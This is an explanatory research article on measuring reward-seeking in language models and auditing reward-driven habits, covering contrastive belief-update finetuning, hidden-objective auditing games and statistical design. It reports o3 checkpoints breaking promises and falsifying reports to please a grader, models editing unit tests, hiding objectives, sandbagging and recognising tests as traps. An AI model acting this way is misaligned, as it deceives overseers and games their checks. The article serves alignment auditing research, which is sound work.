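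*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model has a concept of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. Earning a high reward is not enough, since an agent that runs right in CoinRun scores well without representing a grader.

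The earlier tests can miss reward-seeking. In a frozen-policy test, adding or removing a tag makes no difference if the grader would reward the intended behaviour either way. In a retraining test, a reward-seeker that infers the new reward will adapt to it, and its old behaviour will look like an ordinary habit that is no longer rewarded. GRPO can't select against reward-seeking either. If the model solves a problem in one rollout to help the user and gives the same solution in another to get a high score from the grader, both rollouts get the same score and the same advantage.

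A model can act on a belief without writing it down, so an auditor who reads only its written reasoning can miss the belief. Højmark and colleagues gave two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking. The checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. In one case, a checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, noticed stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and returned 4.

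### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To break the link between approval and intended behaviour, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. Their method builds on synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks written as though some claim were true. The contrastive version works as follows:

1. Choose a feature with two mutually exclusive forms. A Python programmer can build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or a longer for-loop, for example. The researchers also used single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. They chose these features because neither form is the correct one.
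2. Choose an authority to oppose the grader. The researchers used the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law.
3. Describe a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and the other authority prefers loops. A language model expands this description into about 4,600 documents for each authority, matched in total length.
4. Produce a second set of documents with the two preferences swapped.
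5. Train one copy of the model on each set, give both copies the same tasks, and count the comprehensions.

The documents describe what the authorities want but never show an AI model complying, because the copies might simply imitate it. The measure is

gap = P(comprehension | grader wants comprehensions, other wants loops) − P(comprehension | grader wants loops, other wants comprehensions)

A positive gap means that the model's behaviour shifts towards what it believes the grader rewards. Subtracting one copy's rate from the other's cancels anything that affects both equally. Suppose a model normally uses comprehensions 50% of the time, reading about them adds 10 percentage points, and believing that the grader rewards or penalises them adds or removes 20 points. The two copies then use comprehensions 80% and 40% of the time. The 40-point gap is twice the effect of the belief about the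 grader, and the 10 points from reading cancel out.

The documents include an opposing authority because the researchers' first attempts, which used documents about one authority at a time, failed. They tested those documents on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions and reasoned that the leadership would want to comply. Similarly, a model that cares only about its users might infer that they want whatever the grader rewards. It can't easily infer this if it has read that users want the opposite.

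### Why not put it in the prompt?

Telling the model in its prompt what the grader rewards would take far fewer resources than training it on 9,200 documents, but the model might not believe the claims, which are false and often implausible. It might also recognise the conflict as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants.

Højmark and colleagues tried stating the authorities' preferences in the prompt. Models often ignored these preferences unless the instructions told them to consider each authority. When the researchers ordered a model to serve one authority above all others, the test correctly identified that authority. Without such an order, both o3 checkpoints favoured the grader, but by how much depended on where in the prompt the preferences appeared. In some positions, the early checkpoint had the larger gap between the grader and the other authorities. When the preferences were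 in the user's message, the gap between grader and users was larger for the late checkpoint (69 points, against 56 for the early one), while the gap between grader and leadership was about the same (48 for the late checkpoint and 50 for the early one).

The problem is clearer in GPT-5.5, a later model with safety training. When the preferences were in the user's message, its two grader gaps were +19 and +40 points. The researchers then added one line that tends to make models reason about whether they are being tested, and the gaps changed to −9 and −5. One transcript includes reasoning about whether the grader's preference was a "trap".

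The researchers expected reward-seeking to rise between the o3 checkpoints. The document version showed this rise and the prompt version didn't, which they also count against the prompt version. This is weaker evidence, because they can't use their expectation to tell which of two conflicting measures is right. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps in the prompt version regardless of how reward-seeking it was.

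### Coding style during the o3 run

The researchers applied the document method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 training run without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 coding tasks.

Three of the six pairs leave out the grader and serve as controls. The forum version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* explains that if the documents simply made a model follow any authority they described, the gap would rise for every pair, including the one that sets OpenAI's leadership against EU law.

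The researchers converted each rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before averaging over the 14 tasks, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. The average gap in the grader's favour rose between the early and late checkpoints against all three opponents, with a probability that rounds to 1.000 in their statistical model. The gaps between other authorities changed much less, which is the evidence that the change is specific to the grader. A rise alone would not show this, because the gap between users and EU law probably rose too (probability 0.98).

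These probabilities account for random variation in the sampled answers but not in the fine-tuning, because the researchers trained each copy only once. They repeated one setting five times on a smaller model with an earlier recipe, and the final rates were within four points of each other. But any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger.

Results also varied by task. The rise was clear on short Python problems. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and EU law almost certainly rose, but the probability that the gap between grader and users rose was only 0.17. On longer programming exercises, the probability of a rise ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the three grader pairs. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that these tasks may bring out less reward-seeking, or that models may recall the documents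 less often while working on them.

Even a consistent rise would not show that reward caused it, because the comparison covers only early and late checkpoints of one run. There was no second run on random or yoked rewards to measure how much the gap would have changed anyway.

### Keeping a promise

The researchers also tested honesty, because a model that uses the wrong quotation marks harms nobody. In a task called Broken Promises Coding, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work, and it needs administrator rights to use the tool. To get those rights, it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It can then break the promise or leave the task unfinished.

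One set of documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set said that the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership demanded completing the task at all costs. Each copy attempted the task about 300 times.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
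|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. An ordinary honesty test that appeared to reward honesty could therefore have made the late checkpoint look safer.

In a second task, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

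### Models with known objectives

Nobody knows an o3 checkpoint's objective in advance, so these results can't show whether the method measures the right thing. To test this, Højmark and colleagues built three models with known objectives. They instructed gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to act on behalf of the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. They kept the attempts in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction, and trained a separate model on the attempts for each objective.

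On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three models. The model trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On the other three tasks, the method still worked for the grader and leadership models, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

The researchers attribute the result to this model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, so the training had to overcome that preference. The training also seems to have worked less well than it did for the other two models. Asked directly whom it served, this model named users 82% of the time, while the other two named their own authorities 99% and 94% of the time. Compared with the original, it had still moved towards users on all four tasks. This defence is reasonable, but it supports using the method to measure change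 more than using it to find out which authority a model ultimately follows.

A second check used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems scored by unit tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 to 15. Redwood had separately reported that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly, which fits its larger increase.

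The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training had apparently taught these models something more general than how to edit tests. But both comparisons are with the original model. Adding a comparison with a copy trained on the same problems, but with tests it couldn't edit, would show how much of the increase came from cheating and how much from any reinforcement learning on code.

### Belief or salience?

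The documents may change what comes to mind as well as what the model believes. In the promise task, both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than the checkpoint did before reading any documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest. Most of this effect should cancel out in the gap, because both sets of documents discuss honesty. But it makes the separate rates hard to interpret, so the 40% is not a good estimate of how often the early checkpoint would break a promise if it learned only that the grader rewarded completion.

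Subtraction does not help if the model recalls the grader more easily than the grader's opponent. When the o3 checkpoints mentioned the documents' claims in their reasoning, they almost always mentioned the grader's preference and hardly ever anyone else's. Later checkpoints also mentioned the claims more often. The gap could therefore be growing because later checkpoints recall the grader more often, even if they are no more likely to choose it over an authority they also recall.

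The researchers reply that the gap still grew when they counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the documents correctly. But this left very little data, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of ten tasks. An answer also counted even if it recalled only the grader's preference, so the check doesn't show that the models weighed the two authorities.

The researchers still count a model as reward-seeking if it follows the grader because nothing else comes to mind. Such a model is less worrying than one that remembers what its developers want and overrides it, as the late checkpoint did in at least one transcript. It recalled that the leadership demanded honesty, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, made the promise and broke it. The researchers selected this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

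Graders may also come to mind only because they are closely associated with code. The researchers suggest comparing the grader with Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely associated with code, but have not yet done so. They point out that the gap also rose on tasks about topics such as falsified reports and disabled monitors. This only partly answers the objection, because those tasks still required the model to write Python.

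A late checkpoint might also more readily believe that graders care about quotation marks than that OpenAI's leadership does. When the researchers asked an early and a late checkpoint to rate the documents' realism from 1 to 20, the late one gave slightly lower ratings (by 0.2 to 0.9 points), with no clear disadvantage for documents about the other authorities. They consider this weak evidence, because a model's rating of a document it is reading may not reflect how much it believes a document it was trained on.

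### What else the documents change

The method draws conclusions about the original model from copies that have been trained further, and this training can weaken the disposition being measured. On separate tasks where the three authorities disagreed, the models with known objectives sided with their own authority 67–72% of the time before training on the documents and only 37–46% afterwards, though siding with their own authority was still their most common choice by a wide margin. After training on the documents, the gpt-oss-120b model that Redwood had trained to cheat passed an impossible test more often than the original model did (39% against 16%), but it edited the test file no more often (2% for both).

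*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from the same research team, proposes a check for such side effects. An auditor would give the original and retrained models a large, varied set of prompts and look for differences that the new belief can't explain. The list also describes a case in which the training produced the wrong belief. The researchers tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that it would lose knowledge if it scored too well on a benchmark. Sometimes the model concluded that it had already lost the knowledge, and did badly on purpose because it believed it was no longer clever enough to do well.

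A model trained to hold a belief may still recognise it as artificial. The researchers used other language models to search about 80,000 answers for signs of suspicion, then read the flagged ones. They found one in which a model wrote that the information about the grader might be a "red herring". The search could find only doubts that the models wrote down. In the forum discussion, one of the researchers said that fake documents might stop working on more capable models, which would be better at noticing that the claims conflict with their other knowledge.

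The gap also can't show why a model seeks approval. The model might value approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests varying a different belief, whether graders can affect the model's ability to reach its long-term goals. A model that seeks approval only as a means should stop seeking it from graders it believes can't affect those goals.

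## What the tests can miss and how to read their results

A model that tries to please its grader can have dozens of habits with a single cause, and testing the habits one at a time may not reveal that cause. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built a model like this for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and repeats it in simplified form with an open model. The Anthropic team first trained its model on synthetic documents about 52 fictional biases in reward models, then used further training, including reinforcement learning, to teach it to exploit the biases and hide that it was doing so. Such a model might add chocolate to a recipe, give a number needless decimal places, or end an answer about photosynthesis by recommending documentaries.

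In the open version, the later training left out five of the biases, but the model came to exploit those five more often too. If an auditor stopped rewarding chocolate and trained the model again, it would probably still add chocolate, because it had learned to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models. The auditor might wrongly conclude that the habit had nothing to do with reward.

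### Features that nobody named

Every test in an audit needs a candidate feature, so a cause that nobody has thought of goes untested. Marks and colleagues used a blind auditing game to study how hard it is to find the cause. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. With only four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

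People who know the answer can't play again, so Anthropic had AI agents play the same game many times. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, a single agent solved the game 13% of the time and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on other models.

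AuditBench extends the game to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it had the best tool, which used another language model to write varied texts for the audited model to continue. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is easy to check a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy even though it had summaries that described the behaviour directly.

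Asking the model about its own behaviour is unreliable. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the open version of Marks and colleagues' model admitted to reward hacking 0% of the time under a simple baseline method. Marks and colleagues had more success having their model continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, which revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of samples, but the rate was close to zero in the open version.

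An auditor can also look for candidates by comparing the trained model with the original. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this without any hypothesis:

1. Give both models the same ordinary web text.
2. At each position, find the tokens whose scores training raised the most.
3. Count how often each token appears among them, and list the most frequent.

A model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes may favour the word "cake" even in unrelated text. For a model with the 52 biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of them. A preference for long answers would probably be harder to find from a list of tokens, because it has no characteristic word. The list also shows only what training changed, not whether the reward caused the change.

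Preference data is another source of candidates. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a benchmark of human preferences without starting from a list of suspected biases and found that length, formatting and apologetic refusals predicted which answers people preferred. He et al. identified six possible biases, including polished language and needless elaboration, from 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model.

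Wang and colleagues tested what makes a bias easy to find by planting three biases in a reward model, including a preference for answers that open with "Sure". Their language model proposed the right feature most often when many of the sampled answers had it and many did not. A feature in nearly every answer is hard to find because there are few answers without it for comparison.

A suspected feature may also be only part of what the reward favours. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model favoured quotations from named officials in answers about made-up events. This was probably part of a broader preference for made-up content, so a developer who removed only the reward for these quotations would have left the rest of that preference in place.

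### Features that always occur together

If every answer with feature A also has feature B, the data can't show which of the two the reward favours, however many answers the auditor collects.

Some of Chen and colleagues' grid-world tasks have this problem. The agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. If the agent always goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success just as well as being at the goal does. One version of the task adds moving obstacles, which sometimes make the agent stop elsewhere. These stops provide the missing cases of calm water away from the goal.

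The cases that separate two explanations may occur by chance too rarely to wait for. In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) construct an example in which an agent sees such a case only after a long series of correct moves. Each extra move required halves the probability that an agent moving at random gets there, so with 20 moves it is about one in a million. They therefore train the agent with a temporary reward for creating the missing case. For instance, if the current theory is that A raises B, they reward the agent for making A high and B low. They then fit the theory again with the new data.

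With text, an auditor can usually write the missing case herself. But some features can't be separated completely because one includes the other. For example, adding a sentence of doubt makes an answer longer, and cutting another sentence to keep the length the same changes the content. She can write several versions that compensate for the length in different ways. If the score changes similarly in all of them, the doubt is the most likely reason.

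### Edits that create unfamiliar inputs

Separating two features can produce an input unlike anything in training, and the agent may then react to how unfamiliar the input is. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that has met heavy traffic only by day and light traffic only at night. Brightness and traffic both follow the daily cycle of sunlight and human activity, and neither causes the other.

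An auditor could break this correlation by testing the car on a busy road at night, which is unusual but possible. Adding random noise to the car's observations would also weaken the correlation, but it could create scenes that never occur. To train robust agents, Ding and colleagues vary the hidden cause instead of adding uniform noise, so the altered states stay realistic. An auditor can vary the hidden cause in tests for the same reason.

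The auditor also needs a control that is just as strange but leaves the correlation intact, such as daytime traffic in which all the cars are purple. If the agent fails there too, its failure at night is only weak evidence that it relied on brightness.

How a reward model scores a strange answer may also not affect training, because the policy may never write one. Wang and colleagues give a similar reason why a policy may never learn some of the biases they found.

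### When several causes are each enough

Removing one cause of a habit changes nothing if another cause is enough to maintain it. Suppose two parts of a reward, A and B, both favour a habit that would appear in 10% of answers without either. The table shows three invented patterns of results that retraining might produce.

| Parts kept in the reward | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed | Each part adds separately |
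|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A only | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| B only | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the 70-point increase requires both parts, removing either A or B eliminates all of it. Crediting each part with the drop caused by its removal would then account for 140 points, twice the actual increase.

With five parts there are 32 combinations, and each needs several training runs. Training with all five parts, with none, with each one missing, and with each one alone takes only 12 combinations. This shows which parts are enough by themselves and which are necessary, though it can miss a pair that works only together.

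A ceiling effect can make B look redundant. If A alone raises the rate of a habit to 97%, adding B can't raise it much further, even if B strongly favours the habit. Comparing how quickly the habit spreads early in training would show B's contribution better than comparing the final rates.

The behaviour also depends on the model's existing tendencies. A bonus for writing Python can make a model that sometimes writes Python do so more often, but it has nothing to reinforce in a model that never does. If the habit fades after the bonus is removed, the bonus was helping to maintain it, but may not have been the only cause.

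### Reading two results together

The next table pairs the result of a reward test with what happens when the auditor continues training on a decorrelated reward. Each pairing has several possible explanations.

| | The habit persists | The habit fades |
|---|---|---|
| The reward pays for the feature | The payment produced the habit, but the new reward gives no push to remove it. Or another part of the reward also favours it. Or it was there before the payment. | The payment was sustaining the habit against another pressure, such as a KL penalty. Or the new reward overcorrects and penalises it. Or it was already fading. |
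| The reward does not pay for the feature | The habit earns reward indirectly by improving the answers. Or it came from earlier training and costs nothing. Or the model believes that its grader wants it. | The habit accompanied another behaviour that the new reward discourages. Or it drifted down by chance. Or the reward does pay for it, but only on prompts that the test left out. |

*Alignment Tampering* shows how selection can favour a habit that isn't directly rewarded. The four outside reward models that did not favour the word "AI" in paired tests still gave higher average scores to answers containing it when they scored the policy's own answers to pick the best of several. Those answers were probably better in other ways, so choosing the highest-scoring ones would still make the word more common.

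A habit is spurious if it contributes nothing to the task. An auditor can't tell whether a habit is spurious just from seeing it persist after the reward for it is removed. An agent may keep reading files before editing them after a bonus for reading is removed, because reading leads to correct edits. It may also keep adding a pointless phrase because nothing discourages it. To tell the two apart, the auditor has to prevent the behaviour and check whether the agent does the task less well.

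The table leaves out features that the reward favours but the agent never adopts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)*, models trained against judges with planted biases learned to exploit some of the biases, but in two settings they did not. The researchers suspect that the favoured behaviours were too rare in those settings for the model to discover in the time available. The model might have learned them in a longer run, so the absence of a behaviour doesn't show that the reward is safe.

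### How many trials and how many runs

Chance can also explain a result, and the number of trials determines how small a difference an auditor can detect. To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, she needs roughly this many independent trials in each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the false positive rate to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power (the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists). Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680 trials per condition. With 100 per condition, she would miss that rise about four times out of five.

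Several answers to one prompt are not independent trials. If the correlation between them is 0.3, 680 answers, eight to each of 85 prompts, provide about as much information as 219 independent answers. Using the same prompts in both conditions recovers much of the lost information, because differences between prompts then largely cancel out.

In a retraining test, the sample size is the number of training runs. An auditor who trains one model on each reward and tests both on 10,000 prompts can measure precisely how those two models differ, but she still has only one run per reward. Each run should start from a different random seed, which determines, among other things, which answers the model samples.

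Chen and colleagues ran each method with five seeds. The number of reward functions, out of five, that learned the wrong goal mattered most. On a task with lava, the standard method had an average return of 8.70 with a standard deviation of 12.83, so the average is a poor predictor of any one run.

With three runs per reward, the two groups could separate perfectly by chance 10% of the time. With four, this falls to about 3%. If the average results under the two rewards differ by twice the standard deviation between runs, six runs per reward give at least 80% power. If they differ by only one standard deviation, the same power requires about 17 runs per reward.

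Running more seeds repeats the same experiment, so it won't reveal a problem with the experiment itself. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes a failed replication of a well-known reward-hacking result. In the one setting the researchers studied, the reward hacking disappeared when they made the set-up more realistic, and training raised accuracy to more than 70%.

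Testing many features raises the risk of false positives. With 20 independent features that have no effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 features must be significant at the 0.25% level. Detecting the rise from 10% to 15% then takes about 1,300 trials per condition. Wang and colleagues used this correction to select 17 possible biases, then tested them on new prompts. For ten of them, the reward model significantly favoured the feature and a separate judge significantly disfavoured it.

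An average can hide behaviour that appears on only a few prompts. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor and an AI agent examined five models, three trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless. The human identified all five correctly by reading the most suspicious transcripts. The agent's average scores and summaries exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because thousands of other transcripts diluted the evidence.

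The choice of comparison also mattered, because even the harmless models scored worse for misalignment than Anthropic's released model and might have been wrongly flagged if compared with it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports a related problem in detecting models that deliberately underperform. Training meant to bring out their hidden ability sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

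### Showing that an effect is small

A non-significant result doesn't show that there is no effect. An equivalence test can show that the effect is smaller than a margin the auditor chooses in advance. She calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks whether it lies entirely within the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

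Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and a habit appears in 12% of answers without a cue and 13% with it. With 700 independent answers per condition, the interval runs from −1.9 to +3.9 points, which rules out an effect of 5 points or more. With 100 per condition, it runs from −6.7 to +8.7 points, so an effect that large is still possible. Neither difference is significant, but only the larger test is evidence that the cue has little effect.

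The margin is harder to choose for a reward test. GRPO can magnify even a tiny bonus, so the auditor should compare the bonus with the spread of rewards among answers to the same question, not across the whole dataset.

### An invented audit of long comments

In this invented example, a company uses GRPO to train a coding agent. An answer earns 1 point if the code passes its tests. Half the tasks contain the line "This code will be reviewed", and on those a reward model adds a readability score between 0 and 1. The share of answers containing a comment of more than 40 words rises from 12% before training to 64% after. An auditor suspects that the readability score favours long comments.

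She begins with a reward test on 400 answers that have a long comment. Their average readability score is 0.71. When she cuts the comment to one line, the average falls by 0.09 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.11), to 0.62. When she replaces the comment with irrelevant text of the same length, the average is 0.70. Rewording a short comment, her control for the effect of editing, barely changes the score. She can conclude that long comments raise the readability score and that their length matters much more than their content, but not yet that the agent learned to write long comments because they raise the score.

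In the frozen-policy test, she gives both the original model and the trained agent 700 tasks, each with and without the line about review.

| Model | Long comments with the line | Long comments without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13% | 11% | +2 |
| After training | 66% | 61% | +5 |

Training increased the effect of the line by 3 points (90% interval −2 to +8). The whole interval is within the 10-point margin she had set, so she can conclude that the habit depends little on the line. The readability score could still have caused the habit, because a habit can spread beyond the tasks on which it earned reward.

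She then retrains the original model six times with each of three rewards. In the decorrelated version, an answer gets the average of its readability scores with and without the long comment, so adding the comment doesn't change its score. In the random-reward version, she shuffles the readability scores among the answers to each question but keeps the test results as they are.

| Readability score | Long comments in each run | Average |
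|---|---|---|
| Original | 58%, 61%, 64%, 66%, 69%, 72% | 65% |
| Decorrelated | 21%, 26%, 28%, 32%, 35%, 38% | 30% |
| Random | 14%, 19%, 24%, 31%, 36%, 44% | 28% |

Rewarding long comments adds about 35 percentage points (95% interval 28 to 42), or two-thirds of the rise from 12% to 65%. The decorrelated and random versions differ by 2 points, but the 90% interval runs from −8 to +12. Six runs are therefore too few to show that the rest of the readability score affects comments by less than 10 points in either direction.

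Long comments also became more common in all six random-reward runs. If chance drift were equally likely to raise or lower the rate, all six would rise only 1.6% of the time. More likely, comments help the agent plan its code and pass the tests. To check, she tells the trained agent not to write comments, and its pass rate falls from 70% to 63% on 700 tasks. An equally unusual instruction, not to leave blank lines, has no effect on the pass rate. Commenting therefore probably helps the agent, although she hasn't shown that the comments need to be long.

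Finally, she continues training copies of the finished agent, six with each reward. Long comments fall only from 64% to 60% on average with the decorrelated reward, and rise to 67% with the original. When she instead subtracts 0.2 for every long comment, they fall to 9%. Correcting the readability score would therefore prevent much of the habit in a new agent, but the existing agent would need a penalty to unlearn it.
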